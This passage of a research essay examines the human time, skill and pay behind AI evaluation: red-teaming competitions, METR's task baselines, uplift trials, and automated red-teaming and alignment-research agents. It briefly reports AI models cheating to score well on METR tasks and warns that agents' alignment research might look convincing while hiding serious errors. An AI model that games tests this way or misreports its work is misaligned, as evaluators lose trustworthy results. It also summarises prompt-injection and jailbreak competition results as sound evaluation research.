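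Ganguli and colleagues compared hard and easy targets more cleanly, because they assigned one pool of workers to models at random. Workers had the least success against models protected by an Anthropic safety method that generated 16 answers and showed the worker only the two that looked least harmful. Models that Anthropic trained on people's preferences between answers became harder to break as they got larger, judging by the harmlessness ratings, but the workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size.

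It is much less clear whether the share of successful entrants has fallen from year to year. The two Gray Swan competitions had nearly the same success rate per attempt, but the later one allowed only indirect attacks and required entrants to keep the user unaware. In spring 2025, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. A session can contain several attempts, so the 27.1% can't be compared with the later competition's 3.2% per attempt.

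The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the series in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and current models in each round, which keeps the test relevant but makes trends hard to measure. Keeping a few old scenarios and one old model in every round would make trends easier to measure.

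Developers also learn more from a successful attack on a system that is hard to break. Attacks that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time when the researchers reran them on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. If only a few people can break the strongest systems, a leaderboard that counts every success equally will understate how much those people contribute. These results are probably the best evidence in the competition data that skill matters more as models improve.

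### Who can afford to compete

Unlike crowdwork, prize competitions don't pay for failed attempts. In the spring 2025 competition, Gray Swan introduced new targets every week and rewarded the total number of successes, speed, and being first to break a target. Rewards for quantity favour people with many free hours. Rewards for speed favour people who are free when new targets open over equally able people who are at work that day.

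The average prize, $86, was small for the effort involved. If an attempt took two minutes, which is only a guess, the average entrant spent 30 hours on the first competition and about 20 on the second. That works out to about $3 an hour for the first and $4 for the second, compared with at least $15 for Anthropic's crowdworkers. Many entrants probably won nothing. People may still enter to learn, to build a reputation or because they enjoy it, but someone who needs the money would do better to take paid work. Some capable people may therefore be missing from the leaderboards because they needed to earn money.

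A fixed wage, by contrast, rewards repetition, as the template attacks on Anthropic's models show. An organiser could pay entrants a modest sum for a set number of hours and add a bonus for each new kind of weakness they find. That would let poorer entrants take part while rewarding repetition less.

Developers' own bounties have similar problems, and some also select their entrants. Anthropic announced an expansion of its model safety bounty in 2024. Feffer and colleagues list a 2025 exercise on Anthropic's safety filters among those that used subject specialists. The exercise offered money and appealed to participants' wish to make AI safer. If specialists do well in such an exercise, that is little evidence of what the general public could do with the same free time.

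OpenAI and Anthropic also sponsored both of the Gray Swan competitions in the table. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection and other developers are sponsoring a three-week public bounty with large prizes, in which people attack agents set up as customers would use them. The report, which comes from a sponsor, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind.

Competitions can also test what AI systems can do, though these may attract far fewer entrants. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), from the nonprofit Palisade Research, describes a hacking contest in which teams built AI agents to solve the puzzles. Its acknowledgements name five outside teams that designed agents, including one with seven listed members and another with only one. Palisade's own staff also ran an agent, which came second among the AI teams.

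Building a working agent takes more software skill and preparation than typing into a web page, which may be why so few teams took part. Such contests were also new, and Palisade's researchers knew of only one similar one, run by the American defence research agency DARPA. The one-person team suggests that a capable programmer with enough free time can compete alone.

### Which data separate skill from hours

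Of these exercises, Anthropic's crowdwork comes closest to separating the effects of skill and time. Its estimates for workers separate success per attempt from the number of attempts, though they don't separate talent from practice. The researchers also released the attacks for others to study. The headline totals from the Gray Swan competitions don't separate skill from time because they combine everyone's attempts. The comparison of crowds and experts that includes DEF CON doesn't either, because the two groups differed in skill, time and access.

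The Gray Swan records could probably support a better test. The company gave the full data from the late 2025 competition to UK AISI and its American counterpart. If the data include a code for each entrant, either body could compare everyone's first 100 attempts on the same model and scenarios. Any remaining differences could reflect experience from before the competition, but not persistence. The comparison wouldn't measure the hours people spent thinking between attempts, so organisers would have to ask entrants to log their time.

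## Studies that need people as test subjects or benchmarks

Some evaluations give no result until enough people of a particular kind have taken part, whereas the organiser of a red-teaming competition can learn something from whoever turns up. To find out whether an AI agent can do a day's programming, an evaluator has to know what a programmer can do in a day. Testing whether a chatbot helps beginners in a laboratory requires a laboratory and two groups of beginners, one with the chatbot and one without.

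### How METR times people

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, describes a model by its "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how METR gets the human times, which are its human baselines. For most tasks longer than a minute, the procedure goes roughly like this:

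1. Choose a self-contained piece of work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity that a program can score.
2. Hire people with a relevant background, and give them the same working environment as the agent.
3. Time them, and record their screens and sound to catch cheating.
4. Discard the failures and any attempts with problems, such as the use of banned AI tools.
5. Take the geometric mean of the remaining times. If two people succeed in two hours and eight hours, this gives four hours, while an ordinary average would give five.

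METR then runs the model on every task and fits a curve:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%, so the model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h. If every human time were 20% too low, the model's time horizon would also come out 20% too low.

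Most of the people METR hires attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR's advertisement *Contractor Software Engineers*, apparently from the winter of 2024–25, offered $100 an hour. Anyone who completed a task earned a bonus of $50 for each hour it took people on average, and the fastest earned another $100 per hour. Applicants didn't need formal credentials if they did well on a paid sample task. They could choose their own hours but had to work at least 16 by the end of January, which many working programmers could have managed alongside a job.

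Kwa and colleagues used over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR's own staff did 249 of these, on tasks that last only seconds, because the usual set-up adds too much delay to time them. Contractors did the other 558 and succeeded in 286. (An appendix gives about 460 attempts for the same number of successes, so the success rate was somewhere between 51% and 62%.)

At $100 an hour, all 2,529 hours would cost about $253,000 before bonuses. METR probably paid less, since its advertisement mentions a recent pay rise. In a reply to the online post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's researchers put METR's spending on baselines at over $150,000.

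Discarding failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The task contributor gives the example of one task that takes people one to ten hours and another that takes one to a hundred. METR mostly stopped people at about eight hours, so the successful attempts at both tasks would have about the same average. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the bias but defend the choice. They say many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, and the bonuses gave contractors a reason to abandon a hard task for one that was more likely to pay.

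The choice of people also affects the measurement. When METR had outside contractors fix problems in its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Hiring more contractors would make their average time more precise, but only maintainers can show how long the work takes someone who knows the software, and most projects have few maintainers.

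### Where the measured times run out

METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five, and the other 26 have only estimates.

An estimate of a task's length can be unreliable. Nobody METR hired completed the contributor's task, so METR's main evidence of its length was the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. The contributor and the tester both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor believes they were both honest but dislikes the incentive, and points out that the easy version of the task was listed at 18 hours in METR's data and the hard version at ten.

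When the contributor repeated METR's analysis without any estimated tasks, the trend hardly changed, possibly because most of those tasks were so hard that models always failed them, so their exact lengths made little difference. That was in 2025, and stronger models now succeed at much longer tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes even the larger set as nearly saturated. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

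Longer tasks quickly become expensive. Ten attempts at a 40-hour task cost $40,000 at METR's advertised rate of $100 an hour. If all ten people succeed, bonuses of $2,000 each and another $4,000 for the fastest bring the total to $64,000. On METR's longer tasks, though, people often failed more than half the time. If half fail, ten successes require about 20 attempts, and the total rises to $104,000, or less if the people who fail give up early.

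Other employers hire for the same work. Mercor, a company that supplies specialists to AI laboratories, offers $75–90 an hour for attempts at machine-learning research tasks in its advertisement *ML Research Engineer*, and asks for at least 20 hours a week. At those rates, ten 40-hour attempts would cost $30,000–36,000. An advertisement on the recruitment site hackajob, apparently for the same role, allows each contractor only one attempt per task because a second would measure memory. Ten baselines for the same task therefore require ten people, each with at least a week free.

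Wages probably aren't the only reason METR has so few long baselines. Three eight-hour attempts at each of the 26 unmeasured tasks would take 624 hours and cost about $62,000. That is well below what METR had already spent, though the real cost would be higher because many of the tasks are longer than eight hours and many attempts would fail. In episode 47 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk, METR's David Rein explained that creating the tasks was harder and more expensive than timing people on them. METR was also short of staff to do it.

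New tasks don't stay useful for long either. METR estimated in January that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. If that continued, a set of tasks that raised METR's upper limit from 16 hours to 40 would stay useful for only about four more months. METR and the research group Epoch AI have built a different kind of test, MirrorCode, in which agents recreate an existing program without seeing its code. The original program presumably supplies the right answers, which should save test writers work, but someone still has to judge how long a person would take. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, current agents can already complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

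### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

METR also studies how much AI speeds up programmers. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, it paid experienced developers (16 of them, according to Fortune) $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. Developers listed each task in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) notes that the developers believed AI was making them faster, so METR could not have discovered the slowdown by asking them.

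METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and cut the pay to $50 an hour. This time, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both results were uncertain enough that AI may have made no difference. METR (2026) explained in February why it considered the results unreliable and was changing the trial.

Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of the participants METR surveyed, between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. METR thinks the true benefit of AI was probably larger than it measured, because the missing people and tasks were the ones for which developers expected AI to help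 most.

The error could be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of five tasks and five hours on each of the others, or 30% overall. If the developer withholds the five tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving is only 10%. Recruiting a thousand more developers who do the same would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

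When METR tried to repeat its study, it collected data on more than 800 tasks, from over three times as many developers as in the first trial. METR believes that a minority of developers and tasks were missing. The Next Web overstated the problem when it reported that METR couldn't repeat the study because developers refused to take part.

METR attributes the refusals mainly to developers' growing expectations of AI but thinks the pay cut probably contributed. It can't say how much, because expectations and pay changed at the same time. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The 18 extra hours of work without AI would earn $900 at the new rate and $2,700 at the old one. Some people would probably do the extra work for $2,700 but not for $900. METR could check by offering $50 an hour to a random half of the developers it invites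 and $150 to the rest, then comparing how many accept and which tasks they submit.

More free time would probably have done little to help. The developers were already qualified, and METR was paying them to work on projects they chose, but they were reluctant to give up a tool. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It could also set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less realistic than the developers' own work. A third option is to have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. METR expects that developers would then withhold fewer tasks but that more people would refuse to join. By June 2026 it had also published a survey and other non-experimental evidence. A survey takes much less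 of each person's time, but it relies on the kind of self-assessment that was wrong in the first trial.

### A trial that needed beginners

Some studies need beginners as test subjects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The uplift trial had 153 participants and five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All participants could use the internet. A randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models without some of their usual safeguards, while the rest could not use AI chatbots.

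Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. One of these was growing cells, which 69% of the AI group completed, compared with 55% of the other group. None of these differences was statistically significant among all the participants.

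The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most people would meet that requirement, so skill could hardly have limited recruitment. The time requirement was much stricter. Participants had to attend four-hour sessions five days a week for eight weeks, 39 sessions in all, at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers advertised at universities around Boston, on social media and recruitment sites, and at community events, and 81% of the people they enrolled were undergraduates. The trial ran from late June to late August, when most students are on holiday, and recruiting would probably have been much harder during term.

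Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study. Attendance was very good. Of the 153 participants, 128 came to at least 35 sessions, and the average was 37. Together they spent about 22,600 hours in sessions, nine times as many as METR needed for its baselines. At an assumed $20 an hour, the participants' time alone would cost about $450,000.

The participants also needed a secure laboratory, where they worked in morning or afternoon shifts so there would be enough space and workstations. The two groups used separate areas. Staff gave safety training and collected and assessed samples, but didn't teach the techniques. The researchers told participants not to study between sessions, so people with free evenings couldn't add useful hours at home.

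Even so, the trial was too small to reliably detect even a large benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the group without AI and 40.4% of the group with it to complete the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and few people succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

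The researchers would need about 250 people in each group, or 500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, according to the usual formula for comparing two percentages. In the same laboratory, that would take more than three summers, and the AI models would change in the meantime. Two new ones came out during the eight weeks of this trial. A larger trial would therefore need several laboratories at once, and money could pay for these only if suitable ones were available. Researchers could instead get more information from each person. When Hong and colleagues counted the steps that people completed within each task, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, though this analysis was exploratory.

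Using beginners also limits what the trial can show about the models. About 40% of the participants with AI access never uploaded an image for the model to examine, despite four hours of training in using chatbots. Participants who used AI more didn't do noticeably better on the cell-growing task, but they may still have asked poor questions. More skilled users might have gained more from the models. Giving participants more training would test this, but it would take more of each person's time, and the results would no longer apply to people without that training.

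### Test questions that only specialists can check

Written tests also need people to write the questions and other people to check the answers. Both jobs get harder as models improve. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions written by specialists, excluded questions that the best models of the time could answer, as Kwa and colleagues note. This kind of filtering tends to keep faulty questions.

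Suppose that specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and the organisers remove every question where a model's answer matches the official one. A model that correctly answers 80% of the other 950 leaves 190 of them in the test. It will rarely give the same wrong answer as the specialist on the 50 faulty questions, so nearly all of those stay in too, and the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%. To find them, the organisers need people who know each subject well enough to disagree with the specialist who wrote the question. Having two reviewers each spend an hour on every one of the 240 remaining questions would take 480 hours in total, and chemists could not review the history questions. FrontierMath, a test written by mathematicians, covers a single field, but its reviewers have to be able to follow research-level mathematics.

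A high error rate may therefore mean that there were too few qualified reviewers, but METR's tasks show why it is only weak evidence of this. METR had confirmed that at least one person could complete each of the 170 tasks in its original set. In January 2026, it still removed 15 and changed the definitions of another 40, almost a third of the set. Usually, the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained a mistake, or a model could easily get a good score by cheating. More reviewers might have caught the confusing instructions, but some of the opportunities to cheat may have been noticeable only once models were good enough to exploit them.

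Checking test tasks is easy when many people are qualified to do it. METR wrote 71 very short tasks, such as choosing which file is likely to contain a password, and dropped the five that more than one person got wrong. Its own staff could check each task in seconds. The same check on a virology question would require several virologists.

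## Experiments that set human testers against automated ones

If there are too few virologists or programmers to test AI systems, software might do some of their work. Whether that would end the shortage depends on which tasks it takes over. A program can write thousands of attacks overnight, but if an expert has to read the replies, the expert's time still limits how much testing gets done.

### How a program attacks a model

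In automated red-teaming, an AI system generates and refines the attacks. Many methods use the same loop. An attacker model sends an input to the system under test, and a scorer, often another model, rates how far the reply shows the failure the tester is looking for. The attacker uses the rating to revise its input, and the loop repeats until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. When Feffer and colleagues simulated red-teaming exercises, the attacks their model wrote didn't work until they added a loop of this kind.

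A person still has to choose the harm, define success and write the attacker's instructions, whose wording alone can change the success rate. A poor scorer can also make the results useless. If a scorer wrongly flags one harmless reply in a hundred, a program that makes 1,000 attempts on a perfectly safe system will report about ten successes, and someone has to read them to find out that none is real.

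Researchers now write mostly about automated methods, which account for 190 of the 228 works that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. Practitioners seem to have been slower to trust them. Eleven of the 15 red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available.

### Scripts and hand-typed attacks on the same puzzles

Crucible is a free website where people try to get past the defences of language models, for example by making a chatbot reveal a secret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 of Crucible's puzzles. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and develops automated red-teaming tools.

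A user's work on a puzzle counted as automated if any of it appeared to come from a script. That was true in only about 5% of cases, although Crucible supplied sample code.

| How the user worked on a puzzle | Cases | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With scripts only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both | 187 | 63.1% |
| Any use of scripts | 347 | 69.5% |

Scripts had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, so the gap isn't explained by people using scripts on easier puzzles. But users chose whether to write a script. Those who did could program and were probably more determined, and either trait could explain some of their success.

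Scripts also make more attempts. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 8 attempts per manual session and 472.5 per automated session. The automated figure can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total. If the manual figure is correct, the automated average was closer to 72. About 2% of all attempts succeeded. At that rate, 8 attempts give a 15% chance of at least one success and 72 give a 76% chance, so the number of attempts alone could produce a gap this large.

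People who succeeded by hand were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for scripts. This says little about ability, as Mulla and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody writes a script for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes. (They call the manual solutions 5.2 times as fast, though these medians imply nearly eight.)

It is hard to say which puzzles people still solve better than scripts. Hand-typed attacks had the higher success rate on five puzzles, but very few people used scripts on any of these. On one of them, 9% of the people working by hand succeeded and neither of the two people using scripts did. Mulla and colleagues think people do better when a puzzle needs a creative leap or an understanding of complicated context. That is plausible, but in their data people had a 13-minute advantage on puzzles that call for systematic search, which should suit a script.

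"The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming" recommends that people find promising ideas and scripts try out the variations. On Crucible, the platform it studied, users who combined manual work with scripts did worse than those who only used scripts, though this may be because people turned to scripts after failing by hand. Crucible would have to assign the method at random to find out.

The results show that scripts help people who can write them, but not that software replaces skill. *AIRTBench* (2025) comes closer to testing the software itself, because a language model gets the same description and starter code that people get on Crucible and has to solve the puzzle alone. The people it is compared with are still self-selected.

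*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested an AI agent, ARTEMIS, against professionals at finding flaws in ordinary computer systems. ARTEMIS worked through typed commands, which hurt it on one target but helped it find a flaw in an old server whose page modern browsers refused to load. None of the professionals found that flaw. ARTEMIS and the professionals together would have found more than either alone, at least on the network tested.

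### Repairing models against a scoreboard

Anthropic has tested whether agents can do the work of safety researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that agents outperformed people on one research problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They say a lack of human researchers holds back alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended.

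In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, received a score and tried again.

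The score came from three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the safety gap that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. The researchers took the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so a method that failed to improve one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

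The agents reduced all ten failures. Their leading methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each, and Chen and colleagues implemented their ideas. After the agents had worked for an average of 6.4 hours, their best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

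Anthropic warns against treating this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. It instead takes the result as support for having Claude find promising methods and people refine them.

The scoring made this handicap worse. A researcher whose idea improved three benchmarks but slightly harmed the fourth got zero and had no chance to notice and correct the problem. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the agents had very little to beat. Letting all 28 people iterate for 48 hours, as the agents could, would cost about $200,000 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

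The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of about two percentage points, the top one would look about five points better than it was. The same errors would make the best of four human ideas look about two points better.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. But the 20% is an average over six people. The summary also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that one person closed roughly 60–70% of the gap without running any experiments.

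Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction. This is fairly good evidence that the agents didn't need an expert's guidance on these problems, for which others had already published the relevant methods and built the tests. Anthropic's blog version was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title describes the result better, because it drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized".

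### Research questions without a scoreboard

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when a model's data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and time on graphics processors. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

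Both authors rejected the work they received, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing failing rented machines. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

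The agents' main weakness was judgement. They had reasonable ideas but dropped them after quick tests on small datasets. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model credit unspent.

AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewing program never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. These results don't show that AI can judge research without being able to do it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a program that rejects everything would have appeared to judge them just as well. To tell the difference, they would need some good papers and experts to identify them.

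Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures weren't limited to one model.

The agents in this study and in Anthropic's both ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The software around the model differed, but the more important difference was probably that Anthropic's agents got a score after every attempt, while the agents in this study had to judge their own progress. Evaluators who design a new test have to do the same. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because grading each one took days of work by an expert on its exact question.

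### The budget at which people become better value

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour in model fees. An hourly price is a poor guide to value if the agent stops improving after a day, so METR (2026) proposes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which human and AI work buy the same improvement. Agents are better value on smaller budgets and people on larger ones.

If A(x) is the percentage improvement an agent achieves with x dollars, and c is the human cost of each 1%, the horizon is the budget x at which

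A(x) = x / c

People catch up with agents because agents tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then level off, while people keep finding more at a roughly steady cost per improvement. Running the same agent twice doesn't help much, since it mostly finds the same improvements.

METR estimated the cost of human work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. It interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the hours of work that went into each record. Both methods gave an estimate of around 16 hours for each 1% speed-up. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

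METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, starting from a record set in March 2026. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest. Its final speed-up was about 1.5%, while $3,300 of human work would have produced a speed-up of about 1.3%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions.

These figures depend heavily on the human price, as METR shows by varying it:

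| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true cost may well be above $2,500, because METR left out the roughly 500 hours that one contestant spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that time adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours spent on each record METR asked about.

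Other details suggest that the horizons are too high. The contest's maintainer would accept only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". But the agents probably wasted money on experiments, which suggests that the horizons are too low. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR didn't test newer models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

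Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has a much more favourable estimate: leading models do tasks at the limit of their time horizon, where they succeed half the time, for about 3% of the human cost. The two results are compatible because METR's agents started from a program that people had been speeding up for almost two years, so most of the easy gains had already been made.

A training-speed contest is only a rough proxy for evaluation because progress in it can be measured with a clock. Anyone with the hardware can check a claimed improvement by running the program enough times. Red-teaming has no such measure, since nobody knows how many weaknesses remain and fifty successful attacks may all exploit the same one. METR limits its method to problems with a fixed metric and notes that much of AI research doesn't have one. Researchers could estimate a horizon for red-teaming from the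 cost of finding each distinct, confirmed weakness, but experts would first have to decide which weaknesses are distinct.

### Whether less skilled people can now do more

Some recent work suggests that people will need less skill to test AI systems. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a tool from Dreadnode in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that takes a goal in ordinary language, chooses and runs the attacks, and writes a report. They say it reduces weeks of work to hours. In their trial on Meta's Llama Scout, about 85% of attacks succeeded without anyone writing code. A tool like this could help a child-protection team that has no programmer. But Dreadnode's own specialists ran the trial, so it doesn't show what a beginner would achieve.

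Attacks are also becoming very cheap. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports an average cost of at most ten cents per successful attack on one type of AI agent. At ten cents each, 10,000 successful attacks cost $1,000, but a reviewer who spends three minutes on each would need 500 hours to read them all, or about three months of full-time work. The reviewer could read a sample or have a model sort them, but someone would need to check the model's sorting.

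There is stronger evidence that automation raises the value of people who can design tests and judge results. Two useless runs looked productive in METR's raw scores until its staff checked them. Chen and colleagues had to validate every benchmark before the agents could start, and they note that agents have no benchmark to work with when a failure is too new or rare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes manual red-teaming as still critical for finding new kinds of attack.

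*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which agents' research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. None of the experiments above shows this, and it would be hard to show because someone would have to find the errors.

Automation therefore probably lowers the skill needed to repeat known kinds of attack, but not the skill needed to define a new failure or recognise a worthless result. None of these studies tests this directly. To do so, researchers could give the same tool to randomly chosen beginners and to specialists, then have experts count the new weaknesses each group finds, without telling the experts who found them.

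The supply of such experts may also depend on how much routine work is left for people. Zhang and colleagues warn that automation could limit the growth of human red-teaming and testers' chances to develop expertise. A beginner who never runs ordinary attacks may find it harder to learn what a real failure looks like. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) outlines a workshop on tools that support human testers, including ways to check automated attacks against experts' judgement, though these checks would also take up experts' time.

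## Interviews and surveys of the people who do the work

Competition records don't show why some testers gave up or why others never signed up. Researchers have used interviews and surveys to find out, but nearly everyone they asked was already doing the work, so they can only infer what stopped other people.

### Whom the researchers asked

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and on observations of three public events. The researchers belong to the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA). Between August 2023 and May 2024 they interviewed people from their own networks and others whom those people suggested, offering $25 for each half hour. Most interviewees worked on AI in companies, universities or government. Six had taken part in one of the events, and three of those six were community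 college students. ARVA was a partner in one of the events, the DEF CON exercise, so it had some stake in public red-teaming looking worthwhile.

*Organization Matters* draws on 17 interviews in China with company testers, university researchers and engineers who did red-teaming on top of their main job, among others. The interviewees' average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners who build, reuse or evaluate red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke harmful answers.

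The largest sample is in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, for which AWU-CWA (a union of workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025. They then interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The workers rate search results, moderate content and correct chatbots' answers, and only some do red-teaming. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks. That probably attracted people with complaints, so the percentages below may not hold for data workers in general.

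None of the four studies looked for people who had turned the work down or had never heard of it. For example, a nurse who couldn't get a day off for a public event wouldn't appear in any of them.

### Which knowledge was missing

The people Singh and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what testers lack. An expert on AI governance complained that developers and their contractors recruited almost anyone, without basic training in red-teaming. The expert saw little reason to trust the results. A doctor who also works in machine learning said instead that she had read many papers in which computer scientists had clearly not involved a doctor, and had set up the task badly or trained a model that was no use in medicine.

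Both may be right, since each was describing people working outside their expertise. "Too few skilled testers" can therefore mean that a developer lacks people who understand how models fail, or that it has plenty of them but no doctors.

More experience doesn't always help. Practitioners told the researchers that people who know the systems well can become complacent and look only for familiar failures. One had noticed that testers with a list of known risks kept returning to it, even when he encouraged them to look beyond it.

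Knowledge of users seems to be missing more often than technical skill, at least inside companies. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people who build datasets tended to overlook who would use a model, in what situation, and whether harm came from one message or a long exchange. The Chinese testers rarely drew on research about users. When the interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers that differed from person to person. One of them, an engineer, tested a psychological therapy system alongside his main job. Former patients, who aren't rare, might well notice failures that he would miss.

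Some companies also recruit skilled people and then make little use of their skills. A worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the employer had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, but with one exception gave them the same tasks as everyone else. Google used to encourage its raters to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge. According to the survey's organisers, in late 2024 it began encouraging them to judge whatever parts they understood.

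Nearly half of respondents (46%) said they were given tasks several times a week or more that they had too little training for. One fact-checker guessed that poor instructions caused about 75% of the poor or unusable work. If this one person's guess is roughly right, an employer could get better results from the same people by spending more on preparation.

### Why a free hour may not be usable

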